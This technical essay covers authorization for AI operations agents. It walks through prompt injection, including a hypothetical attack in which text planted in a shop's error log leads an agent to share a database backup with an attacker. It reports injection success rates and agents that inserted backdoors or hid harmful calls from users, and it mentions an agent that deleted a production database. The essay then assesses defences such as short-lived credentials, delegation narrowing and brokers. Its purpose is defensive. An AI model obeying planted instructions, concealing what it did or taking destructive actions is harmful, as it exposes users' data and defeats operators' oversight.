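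Like the compiler, an agent can be led to misuse its access by a request, but the request can come from someone who isn't a customer. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization as well as a weakness of language models. The agent is supposed to act on the authority of the person who gave it the task, but an injection lets a stranger use that authority. They note that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, where strangers can also leave instructions. The same is true of a ticket queue or a log.

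Dantuluri and Sundi examined four agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found that three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no built-in limit on which calls a hijacked agent could make. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. They work for a company that sells a product for adding such limits, but they point out that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. Developers who don't add their own limits are relying on the model to refuse an attacker's instructions.

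### From a log entry to a stolen backup

A hypothetical example shows how an ordinary operations task can go wrong. An online shop uses an agent to investigate slow pages. The agent can read logs, restart services, and share database backups with other cloud accounts. It can share backups because the shop keeps spare copies in a second account.

1. The attacker visits the shop and puts crafted text in a field that the shop's software copies into its error log, such as the name of the visitor's browser. This takes no password and no account.
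2. Some hours later the shop slows down for an unrelated reason, and the agent reads the log.
3. The planted text enters the model's input together with the engineers' instructions. It resembles a maintenance note, and presents sharing a backup with a certain account as a routine step for this kind of fault.
4. The model requests the operation. The tool finds the agent's credential and sends the call.
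5. The cloud platform checks the credential, which is valid, and the permission, which covers sharing backups. It shares the backup with the attacker's account.
6. The agent restarts the slow service and reports that the shop is working again.

An attacker could plant the step just as well in a support ticket, since anyone can usually open one. The planted step succeeds because it resembles the agent's ordinary work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built their tests on the same idea. In one kind of scenario, a coding agent that should fix a bug instead inserts a backdoor, a hidden way into the program.

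The shop could have made the call fail by limiting the permission to its own second account. But the agent would still have tried the call, and it might have succeeded with another operation that its permissions allowed.

### Why authentication and audit logs look normal

In the shop, authentication correctly identifies the agent as the sender of the request, and the permission check is also correct. The audit log accurately records that the agent's identity shared a backup, when this happened, and that the operation succeeded, but it doesn't show that a stranger prompted the action. To find that out, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read before it acted, and has to connect one line of that record to the call.

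Credential theft leaves better traces than hijacking, because a hijacked agent still connects from the address and client the defender expects. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses, and Salesloft advised customers to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. Cloudflare could reconstruct the export from leftover logs even though the attacker had deleted the job. Still, defenders may not look at these traces in time, and Cloudflare heard about the theft from its vendors.

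An unusual call from an agent is also weaker evidence of trouble than one from a script, because an agent's calls vary anyway.

The agent's own report may not reveal an attack either. Dziemian and colleagues required attackers to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful call, and an AI judge then scored the agent's final reply, partly on whether it concealed what had happened. Thousands of attacks passed. An engineer could in principle read the full list of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

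### How often hijacking succeeds

A hijacking rate is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the attacks were and how many attempts were made. In tests CAISI published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tested them on another, reaching a success rate of 81%. On five selected malicious tasks, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

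Those models are long out of date, and attack success rates have since fallen a great deal. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI stresses that every model was hijacked at least once and that more capable models were not always harder to hijack.

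Unlike most real attackers, the competitors could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are within a single turn. This bound is reasonable for an average participant, but a per-attempt rate also counts everyone's failed drafts, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. A determined expert may do much better than 0.5%. In a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

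Gray Swan has continued to hold the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes a round as recent as August 2026. According to TechFeed, a benchmark developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen operation. Anthropic used this benchmark in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results. VentureBeat gives figures from the cards for two earlier Anthropic models. The table shows rates without additional safeguards where the sources make that distinction.

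| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, automated attacker that adapts | 7.03% | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark of 1,130 attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
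| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | – | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |

Only the last three rows can be compared with each other. Anthropic published them, and they favour its own model, so the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol should be checked independently. The two rows for Opus 4.8 are more instructive, because they show that attacks succeeded fourteen times as often when the attacker adapted to the model as when the attacks came from a fixed collection. VentureBeat reports a rate of 31% before safeguards when professional testers attacked the model in a web browser.

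Safeguards, meaning extra defences around the model, help more in some cases than in others. They cut the coding figure for Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, but they only cut the 200-attempt figure for Opus 4.6 operating a screen from 78.6% to 57.1%. None of these tests involves an agent repairing live infrastructure from its logs, so the figures are at best a rough guide to that job.

### What a low rate means for a busy agent

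Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, and some observers think further progress will remove the problem. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios, a large improvement over the 31% success rate against its predecessor. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Results also depend on the test. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, yet some attacks on coding tasks still succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. The same article mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

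For an operations agent, the number of attacks matters as much as the success rate. If an agent reads 5,000 log entries, tickets and web pages a day that outsiders can influence, and one in 1,000 contains an attack, it encounters five attacks a day. At the 0.2% success rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5, one attack succeeds every 100 days on average. At 0.5%, one succeeds every 40 days, and at 7.03%, about every three days. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a year at the 0.2% rate would be 1 − 0.998^1825, or about 97%.

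That last figure is probably too high, because attempts aren't independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's 4.7% attack success rate on a single attempt would rise to 99% over 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Some attacks keep failing no matter how often they're repeated. However, real attackers revise their text when it fails, as CAISI's testers did, and they can reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families, so one success may expose many companies.

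The one in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and it is the weakest number in the calculation because nobody has good data on how often real logs and tickets contain attacks aimed at operations agents. An agent that reads only measurements from its own servers, and no text that outsiders can write, might encounter no attacks in a year, so the risk of hijacking is a poor argument against giving it standing access. The owner of an agent that reads public support tickets cannot predict how many attacks it will encounter or how sophisticated they will be.

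Dantuluri and Sundi apply the strictest standard, under which a system is sound only if an agent can't exceed its delegated authority even when an attacker fully controls its model. This is too strict as a general rule, since a fall from 5.5% to 2.0% prevents real attacks, and a company may reasonably accept one unwanted restart every few months. It is the right rule where a single successful attack would be a disaster. If the agent's standing permissions let it share the customer database, even one hijacking every ten years is unacceptable. A better model makes hijackings rarer, but the permissions still determine how much an attacker gets.

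## Credentials issued for one task and then expired

A hijacked or mistaken agent can misuse only the permissions it has at that moment. One alternative to standing access is therefore to give the agent no credential between tasks, create one when a task starts, and let it expire soon afterwards. Such a credential is *ephemeral*. If the permission behind it also ends with the task, the agent has *just-in-time access*. Systems that offer short-lived credentials often leave the permission in place after the task, which removes much of the protection.

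### From a running program to a short-lived token

Suppose an agent has to restart a slow web service. Issuing a credential for the job takes five steps.

1. The platform establishes which program is calling.
2. The agent states its task, including the operation and the service.
3. A *policy decision point*, a component outside the model, allows or refuses the request.
4. An issuer creates a token that covers restarting this service and nothing else.
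5. The agent uses the token, and the token expires.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for the first step. It gives each program an identifier that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments`, and a signed document that proves the identifier belongs to that program.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, issues this document. An administrator registers the program with a central server and lists properties that identify it, such as its user account or its location on disk. Each machine runs a helper, which SPIRE calls an agent although it involves no AI. On an AWS machine, the helper sends the server an identity document from AWS, and the server checks it with AWS. When a program on that machine later requests its identity, the helper gets the program's process number from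 the operating system and looks up the properties of that process. If they match a registered entry, the helper gives the program the signed document.

This proves that the request comes from the right program on the right machine, but not that the model inside the program is doing what its owner wants, because a hijacked agent still runs as the same process. The proof is also only as specific as the registered properties. If an administrator registers a coding agent by user account alone, every program the developer runs will match. SPIFFE also relies on something else to isolate programs well enough to stop one from stealing another's identity documents.

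The policy decision point then decides whether to give this program this permission now. Surapani and colleagues want it to check that the agent is acting for a legitimate user, that the operation and its arguments fit the task, that the timing is right, and that the records are good enough to reconstruct the decision later.

The stated task is the weakest of these inputs because the model writes it, and a hijacked agent can give a convincing reason for sharing a database backup. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about rules that depend on the purpose of a request. If the surrounding system has no reliable source for the purpose, the decision rests on information from the model it is supposed to control.

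### The bootstrap problem

An agent seems to need a credential before it can ask for one. Developers who solve this by storing a permanent key next to the agent recreate the standing access they wanted to remove.

Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox and resolve it by separating an initial identity, which only establishes which program is running, from the authority to act, which the issuer grants after evaluating the request. SPIFFE provides an initial identity without a stored secret. A program needs no token or password to call the helper, because the operating system and cloud platform running the program supply the evidence of its identity.

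SPIRE still needs some outside source of trust. On a machine that no cloud platform can verify, it can use a key in a security chip or a *join token*, a secret that an administrator supplies when installing the helper. The token expires as soon as the helper has used it.

The initial identity should carry no authority to act. An attacker who takes it over can then only make requests, which the policy decision point can refuse. Real systems often relax this a little. In its guidance on agent access, AWS says the role attached to a hosted agent can include baseline permissions that every operation needs, such as writing logs. On AWS's agent hosting service, those permissions apply to everything the agent does, and the service's configuration gives customers no way to narrow them for a single run. Any permissions attached to that role are therefore standing access, so customers should attach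 very few.

### Temporary credentials on AWS

AWS issues short-lived credentials through the AssumeRole operation. The caller names a role, a duration and, optionally, a *session policy* that lists what this session may do. AWS returns an access key ID, a secret key, a session token and the time they expire.

The session gets only the permissions that appear in both the role and the session policy:

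session permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy

A session can do only what both the role and the session policy allow. If the role can read and delete files but the session policy allows only reading, the session can only read. Adding server restarts to the session policy doesn't let the session restart servers if the role can't. In AWS's example, an agent that works with data assumes its role with a read-only policy for 3,600 seconds.

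According to AWS's *AssumeRole* reference page, a session can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, with a default of one hour. A written session policy cannot exceed 2,048 characters, so a long list of individual files or servers may not fit.

In AWS's example, the agent's own code chooses the session policy. This works if the code fixes a policy for each tool and the model can only choose between tools. But if the model can run its own commands in the same environment, it can call AssumeRole without the optional session policy and get credentials with every permission the role allows. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has. The safer design gives the right to assume the role to a separate issuer that the agent cannot change and that always adds the policy.

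Many teams can't set up either version. With a ready-made coding assistant, the developer names a credential in a settings file but cannot insert a session policy into the assistant's calls. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database ran in such a product. For these tools, AWS recommends separate, narrower roles for agents, and permission boundaries, which a security team sets to limit what a role can do. Both reduce the damage an agent can do, but the agent still has the role between tasks.

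### Database accounts that last an hour

HashiCorp's Vault, which manages secrets, goes further by creating and removing the account itself. HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* explains that an administrator first stores the database commands that create an account with certain permissions. When a program with the right Vault token asks for access, Vault runs those commands with a new username and password, and returns both. In the example given, the account lasts one hour, and the program can renew it for up to 24 hours in total. When that time runs out, Vault revokes the account, which removes its permissions along with the password.

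The separate accounts also help investigators trace a suspicious query in the database log to one running copy of one program, because each caller gets its own username. If callers shared an account, the log would show only that one of them had run the query.

Vault also offers *static roles*, in which the account is permanent and Vault changes its password on a schedule. Each change makes old copies of the password useless, but the account keeps its permissions and any program with the right Vault policy can fetch the current password, so static roles don't remove standing access.

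Vault needs its own permanent, privileged database user to create accounts. HashiCorp recommends making a dedicated user for Vault and then letting Vault change the password to one that nobody else knows. Zero standing privilege therefore describes only the agents in such a system. The authority to create access stays with Vault's database user, SPIRE's signing key, or the administrators who write the policies.

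This is usually a good tradeoff. Vault runs fixed code and does not follow instructions in support tickets, so an attacker can't hijack it by writing a ticket. But an attacker who breaks into the issuer by ordinary means gets more access than they could have gotten through any single agent.

An issuer also cannot make a token narrower than the target system supports. Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub App, a kind of integration with its own identity, can already grant one-hour tokens limited to particular repositories and permissions. Railway describes no token that can edit domains but not delete volumes, so issuing a token for each task would not have fixed that part of PocketOS's problem.

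### What a shorter lifetime buys

Cutting a token's life from 90 days to 15 minutes makes it 8,640 times shorter. If a thief copies the token at a random moment in its life, a 90-day token has an average of 45 days left, and a 15-minute token has seven and a half minutes.

Short expiry times help a lot against thieves who find a token late. Nearly all the keys in old logs and tickets would have expired by the time anyone searched for them. In the Drift theft, the attacker logged into Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and exported the support cases on 17 August. A 15-minute token would have been useless by then, unless the attacker also had a refresh token. CNCF, the foundation that hosts SPIFFE and SPIRE, gives the same reason for short-lived keys in its *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*: an attacker cannot reuse one after it expires.

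Shortening a token's lifetime by a factor of 8,640 doesn't reduce the risk of theft by the same factor, because a thief can use the token immediately. The Cloudflare export took just over three minutes, so four such exports would fit into 15 minutes. An attacker who stays on the agent's machine can also copy each new token as it arrives.

Short lifetimes protect far less against a hijacked or mistaken agent. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 15-minute token lasts long enough for one hundred such deletions in a row. An even shorter lifetime would not solve this, because a token that lasts long enough for one legitimate restart also lasts long enough for one deletion. The protection has to come from limiting the token's scope so that it can restart the service but cannot delete anything.

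Removing the permission between tasks is more useful, because it limits when a hijacking can do harm. An agent that reads logs all day but needs write access only for four 15-minute tasks would have that access for one hour in 24, or about 4% of the time. If attacks arrived at random moments and acted at once, about 96% of them would happen while the agent had no write access.

That estimate is too optimistic, because agents read the most logs during outages, which is also when they have write access. Planted text can also stay in the model's context until the agent gets write access.

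### The right to ask

An agent that can renew its token at will has standing access, just like an agent on a server with a permanently attached role. It can cover a day with 96 fifteen-minute tokens, which software can easily request.

To keep a hijacked agent from getting a permission when no task requires it, the issuer has to rely on a fact that the agent can't create. For example, it could grant the right to restart a service only while the monitoring system has an open alert for that service, or the right to deploy only after a developer has accepted a change. It could also require approval from a person.

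Under the alert rule, the agent can still repair a failed service overnight without waking anyone, which is the main advantage of standing access. The rule would also have stopped the attack on the hypothetical online shop, where text planted in a log led the agent to share a database backup with a stranger. Under any sensible policy, an alert about slow pages would permit a restart but not the sharing of backups.

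An attacker may be able to exploit the rule by flooding the website with traffic to trigger an alert. An administrator must also check that the agent has no way to create alerts itself. Even so, the attacker could only restart one service during an outage, which is much less than a permanent role would allow.

### Tokens that work for only one holder

Dantuluri and Sundi describe two standards for *holder-bound tokens*: mutual TLS and Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which Okta's security chief said could have prevented the Drift theft. In both, the client has a private key that it never sends, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. The client proves that it has the private key when it opens the connection, in mutual TLS, or by signing a short statement for each request, in DPoP. The server compares the client's public key with the fingerprint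 and rejects the request if they don't match.

Binding makes a token's lifetime less important, because even a 90-day token is useless without the key. But attackers then have a reason to target the key. When Dantuluri and Sundi gave their simulated attacker the victim's identity document as well as the token, the token worked. They count this as a stated assumption of the design, not a flaw, which is fair, but a developer's laptop may well hold both the token and the key. A security chip can prevent an attacker from copying the key, but not from using it on that machine.

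### Withdrawing access early

Temporary AWS credentials stay valid until they expire, but AWS evaluates the permissions behind them on every request. An administrator who removes those permissions leaves the holder with a valid credential that can't do anything. This is why AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that nobody can revoke these credentials before they expire, even though AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to stop them from working.

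Revocation may take a few minutes to take effect. If an administrator acts soon after AWS issues a 12-hour credential, revocation can still prevent more than 11 hours of misuse, but with a 15-minute credential it prevents less than 15 minutes. It can end an incident but can't prevent a fast one, because if the change takes three minutes to apply, a runaway agent has time for 20 more deletions at nine seconds each, in addition to those it made before anyone noticed.

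An administrator also has to choose how much to cut off. Denying everything to a role stops every session that uses it, and AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that people can lose unsaved work. If twenty agents share a role, stopping a faulty one this way stops the other nineteen, so the person on call has a reason to hesitate. AWS can also block one session by its name or by its *source identity*, a label that nobody can change once the session has it. If the issuer gives each task a separate label, the administrator can block one task without stopping the others. The administrator must then also stop the agent from requesting new sessions, or it can return under another label.

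Even without an emergency, a token's lifetime rarely matches the length of its task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after the task finishes or expire in the middle of it. If a restart takes two minutes, a 15-minute token remains valid for another 13 unless the issuer withdraws it on completion. Longer jobs can outlast their tokens. When an agent uses one AWS role to assume another, as AWS suggests for hosted agents, the second session can last at most an hour. A three-hour database migration would need at least two renewals, and a refusal at either point could leave the database half-converted.

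### Passing authority to sub-agents

Authority can also spread when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text that requests a payment. The main agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent but omits the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can verify its caller but not whether the user authorised the payment.

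Under the OAuth Token Exchange standard (RFC 8693), a program trades one token for another that it can use with the next service, and the new token records who is acting for whom. AWS describes an agent system whose runtime issues a token that ties the user's identity to the agent's. The system uses this kind of exchange when the agent needs outside data.

A record alone does not stop the payment. The important rule is that each step may only narrow authority. If A₀ is what the user granted, A₁ what the main agent passes on, and A₂ what a sub-agent passes on, then

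A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

In the invoice example, the user granted permission only to read messages, so nobody further down the delegation chain could receive permission to pay. RFC 8693 supports narrowing permissions but doesn't guarantee it, so Dantuluri and Sundi rate the standard as only partly meeting this requirement.

*Macaroons*, a token format from 2014, build the rule into the token. The issuer creates a first signature with a secret key. To add a restriction, such as "read only" or "until 15:00", a holder computes

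new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

where HMAC is a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The holder then passes on the restrictions and the newest signature, but not the old one. The recipient can add another restriction the same way, but cannot remove one, because that would require recovering an earlier signature. The issuer, which knows the original key, can recompute the chain and check it.

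Narrowing the authority passed to sub-agents protects against sub-agents better than against the main agent. The main agent must have at least as much authority as it hands out, so an attacker gains the most by hijacking it. In many systems, the main agent's model also decides what each sub-agent needs, so a careless main agent may pass on everything it has without breaking the rule against granting more than it holds.

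### How well agent software controls delegation

Dantuluri and Sundi checked whether existing agent software enforces any of this. They derived eight requirements from four attacks: hijacking an agent that has legitimate authority, replaying a stolen token, tricking an agent into acquiring extra permissions, and taking over a sub-agent. Authority should be traceable to a person, narrow at each step, bound to its holder, short-lived, and revocable. The system should also replace keys automatically, keep a reliable audit log, and make decisions outside the model.

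LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, the three frameworks with no built-in limit on a hijacked agent's calls, met none of the eight requirements by default. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, did better. They provide for short-lived tokens, each tied to one server, but don't require authority to narrow as one agent delegates to another. None of the nine identity and delegation standards that Dantuluri and Sundi compared covered all eight requirements.

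These grades involve a good deal of judgement. Dantuluri and Sundi read the specifications for MCP and the other standards but did not test running systems. They also give MCP different grades for key replacement, revocation and audit in two places. The central finding about LangGraph is firmer, because they ran LangGraph and separate research reached a similar conclusion. Deployed systems may be worse than the specifications. They cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools with no authentication.

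They then built a prototype of about 160 lines that issues narrowed, holder-bound tokens and checks each call. It blocked all four attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions, compared with all of them when it received a broad token.

The last comparison is limited evidence because the design largely determines both numbers. A token that covers everything reaches all 8,100 actions by definition, and the 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks in the simulation. The experiment shows that the prototype correctly enforces a narrow scope once somebody has supplied one, but not that real infrastructure tasks can be described in one or two actions. A compromised sub-agent can still misuse the actions within its scope, and one bad action may be enough to cause harm.

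A decision took about 2.6 microseconds and an exchange about 5.4, far less than the time a model takes to respond. These timings also need careful reading, because Dantuluri and Sundi measured them on a laptop with no live model and had not yet connected the prototype to the frameworks. They reasonably expect the main burden to be running the identity system rather than the delay it adds.

### Choosing a scope before there is a plan

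Every scheme so far needs somebody to write down what the task requires. That is easy for "restart this service" but often impossible for "find out why the site is slow and fix it", because the agent doesn't know the fix until it has diagnosed the problem. The cause might be a stuck process, a full disk or a bad release, and fixing each one requires a different permission.

Ordinary permission systems are also poor at expressing tasks. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "triage these tickets", which states a goal but doesn't list the operations needed. A standard scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify which files matter, what the agent may do with them or when the work is finished. Some research systems try to derive a precise scope from the user's request. But requests are ambiguous, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could produce a wider scope than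 the user intended.

The issuer has to guess how much access a task will need. Too little access stops the agent halfway through an outage, and too much leaves in place much of the risk that short-lived credentials were supposed to remove. A partial answer is to grant access in stages. The agent gets read access to investigate, then requests one specific write permission once it knows the cause. This works well when the issuer can check the diagnosis independently, for example by confirming that a disk is full.

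### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues develop staged access into a proposal called *elastic least privilege*. The agent always has a small *baseline* of permissions, such as reading public issues on GitHub. Its owner sets an *envelope*, the most it may request without a change of policy. A *ceiling* forbids certain combinations. One forbidden combination is reading untrusted text, having private data, and being able to send information out or change something, all in one session. The restriction still applies after the agent gives up a permission, because the model may still have the private data in its context.

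Permissions above the baseline are *leases*, and more powerful permissions expire sooner. In the example settings, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9, and the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight. A read lease therefore lasts up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20.

Each lease also uses up a budget. The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum runs over all current leases, *w* is the weight of each permission, *h* is a surcharge that rises with repeated requests, and *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. With one of the three dangerous properties, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The agent's model can see these prices before it chooses a tool, and it can return a permission early to save money.

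In a worked example, the budget has a capacity of 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. An agent repairing a failed build first reads the code for six minutes, using 1.5 units per minute. It then adds write access for another six minutes, using about 14 units per minute, for a total of 93 units. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240 units.

In the second example, an attacker plants text that makes the agent collect private code from one repository after another in order to publish it. The ceiling blocks publication. The rising price stops the agent at eight private repositories, and the budget runs out soon afterwards, ending its access to all of them. The owner sees a single request for 22 more private repositories, although the job was only to summarise public issues.

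The protection here depends mainly on the ceiling. The budget let the agent read eight private repositories, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure but not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. A patient attacker could get more access by waiting for the budget to refill. On the example settings, a 20-minute lease to write to one public repository uses 180 units, or about 208 once regular requests have increased the amount. The budget regains those 208 units in about 42 minutes, so a hijacked agent could have write access for nearly half of every day, indefinitely, without its owner receiving a request. Different settings would reduce this access but interrupt more legitimate work.

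No test has yet shown that the scheme works in practice. Parkinson and colleagues ran a short simulation with numbers they chose to illustrate the model, and they say it is not an empirical result. They have not built an issuer or measured whether agents respond to prices. The nearest evidence is the earlier experiment with privilege labels on tools, which helped most of the models but not all. That result gives some reason to expect that prices would have an effect, but no grounds for relying on one, because the experiment did not test prices.

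The proposal also allows standing access to return. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. Parkinson and colleagues insist on a review first, because frequent use shows only that the agent needs the permission, and leaving it in place may still be unsafe.

The scheme's guarantees hold only if every credential the agent can reach comes from the issuer. The PocketOS agent got its token from a file, so Railway would have accepted that token even if an issuer had refused the agent permission to delete the volume, charged it a high price or given it a 15-minute lease.

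## Brokers that keep credentials away from the agent

An agent that holds a token for only fifteen minutes can still leak it or use it for the wrong job. A *broker* is a service that holds the credential instead of the agent and makes authenticated calls to the infrastructure on the agent's behalf. For example, the agent asks the broker for a restart and gets back the result, so it never has a key that an attacker could copy.

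A broker can therefore stop the agent from disclosing a credential. Whether it also stops the agent from misusing one depends on which requests the broker allows, and this varies widely between brokers.

### One request through a broker

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker in enough detail to follow a request through it. Suppose an agent has to restart a web service on a server that engineers manage over SSH, a protocol for running commands on a remote machine. The broker has the SSH key.

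1. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so the agent cannot pass itself off as another program.
2. The agent names the key it wants the broker to use, the server, and the kind of command it wants to run. It knows the key's name but not its value.
3. The broker checks its policy and grants the request, refuses it, or requires further approval. If it grants the request, it returns a *handle*, a reference that expires, has a limited number of uses and works only in this session.
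4. The agent sends the handle with the exact command. It adds a sequence number, a random value and the time, so that an attacker who captures the message cannot send it again.
5. The broker compares the command with what it granted, and checks the server's own key to make sure it has reached the right machine. It then runs the command using the SSH key.
6. The broker removes any credentials from the reply, passes the rest to the agent, and logs the request in a form that reveals later tampering.

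It is easy to forget to remove the key from the service's reply. An error message that repeats the caller's request can include the key and put it in the model's context.

Jin and colleagues tested the prototype with prompts that told the agent to reveal its secrets. Two systems that gave secrets directly to the agent disclosed a web API key in every trial, while the broker never did. The test could not show whether the broker prevents unauthorised calls, because no system made one in any trial, including the two without a broker. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, with all the servers on the local machine.

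### How much the agent gets to choose

The simplest broker is a proxy that adds a credential to the agent's requests. Docker's *Credentials* describes one for agents that run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Inside the sandbox, the setting that would normally contain the key contains a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent sends a request to a known service, the proxy inserts the real key. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar proxy for healthcare agents that also limits the destination, size and frequency of requests. The paper points out that an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but doesn't get the keys.

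Access to the proxy may be all an attacker needs. Railway, for example, accepts API operations at a single web address, and the caller puts the operation's name in the body of the request. A proxy that checked only the address would have added the token to a `volumeDelete` request just as it would to a request to change a domain.

A tool server gives the agent less choice, because the agent picks an operation from a list and fills in the inputs. Companies often put a gateway in front of several tool servers. *GatewayBench* (2026) evaluates seven gateways and distinguishes between those that show the agent a single list of every server's tools and those that make it search for tools. With a single list, connecting another server can give new abilities to every agent using the gateway.

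The strictest brokers also check the details of each action before carrying it out. Jin and colleagues call their web component a constrained request constructor rather than a general proxy. Before using the key, it checks the method, host and path, rejects any authorisation header the agent supplies, and compares the body with a permitted format.

| Type of broker | What the agent supplies | What happens to a request for `volumeDelete` |
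|---|---|---|
| Proxy that adds a credential | The whole request | The proxy adds the token and sends it |
| Tool server | A tool's name and its inputs | It fails unless one of the tools can delete volumes |
| Broker that validates and executes | A proposed action with all its parameters | The broker refuses unless its policy allows deleting that volume |

### Looking for the key from inside

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run on 27 September 2026, that tested whether code in an agent's sandbox could find a credential that a broker, Corvic Security Vault, was supposed to hide. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and they tested it in their own account.

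The vault gives the agent's code the name of a *connector*, a record that specifies a service and the stored secret to use with it. When the code calls that service, the vault adds the secret outside the sandbox. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

The first experiment used a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. The code searched for credentials in its environment variables, in 12 places where programs usually keep them, and at the internal addresses from which AWS and Google Cloud issue them to their machines. It also sent requests to three echo services, websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would add the key to a request for an unrelated site. The second experiment used a connector for GitHub, repeated some of these checks, and made a real authenticated call.

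All 16 probes gave the expected result. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, none of the 12 files checked existed, and the cloud addresses did not respond. No key appeared at the echo services. GitHub accepted the authenticated call even though the code making it had no token.

That successful call matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. The FRED experiment had no successful call. FRED expects the key in the web address, but the connector was set up to put it in a header, so FRED replied that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues openly report this as a failure to work with a secure outcome, which is fair. But the failure makes the FRED experiment weaker evidence than the GitHub one, because nothing in it confirms that the vault was sending a usable key anywhere.

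Sixteen probes are a reasonable check that the product does what it should, but far too few to estimate how often it would fail. The researchers did not test whether a server could obtain the key by redirecting the caller to another address. They also did not attack a model with planted instructions.

Their own risk ratings show that hiding the key leaves some risks in place. On a scale up to 25, they rate the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt at 25 without the vault and 4 with it. The risk from a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, and the risk from planted instructions falls from 25 to 12. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but a vendor has little reason to understate how much its product helps.

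### Authority for a single action

*Sovereign Execution Broker* goes much further in controlling how the key is used. In this design, the agent proposes a change and a separate service reviews it. If the service approves, it signs a certificate containing a *contract*, which lists the operation, the target, the parameters, any limits and the level of risk. The agent presents the certificate to the broker, which makes the change only if all of these conditions hold:

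signed ∧ matches the contract ∧ in date ∧ policy current ∧ not revoked ∧ target unchanged ∧ unused ∧ enforceable

Under the last condition, either the cloud platform or the broker must be able to enforce every limit in the contract. If neither can, the broker refuses the request before it creates a credential.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* uses a firewall change to show why this is necessary. An agent has approval to open port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to a range of internal addresses. AWS can restrict a session to adding rules to one particular firewall, but its permission system may be unable to restrict the port or the addresses. With only that protection, a hijacked agent could open a different port to the whole internet. The broker therefore sends the request through its own proxy, which checks the port and addresses against the contract before forwarding the call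 to AWS.

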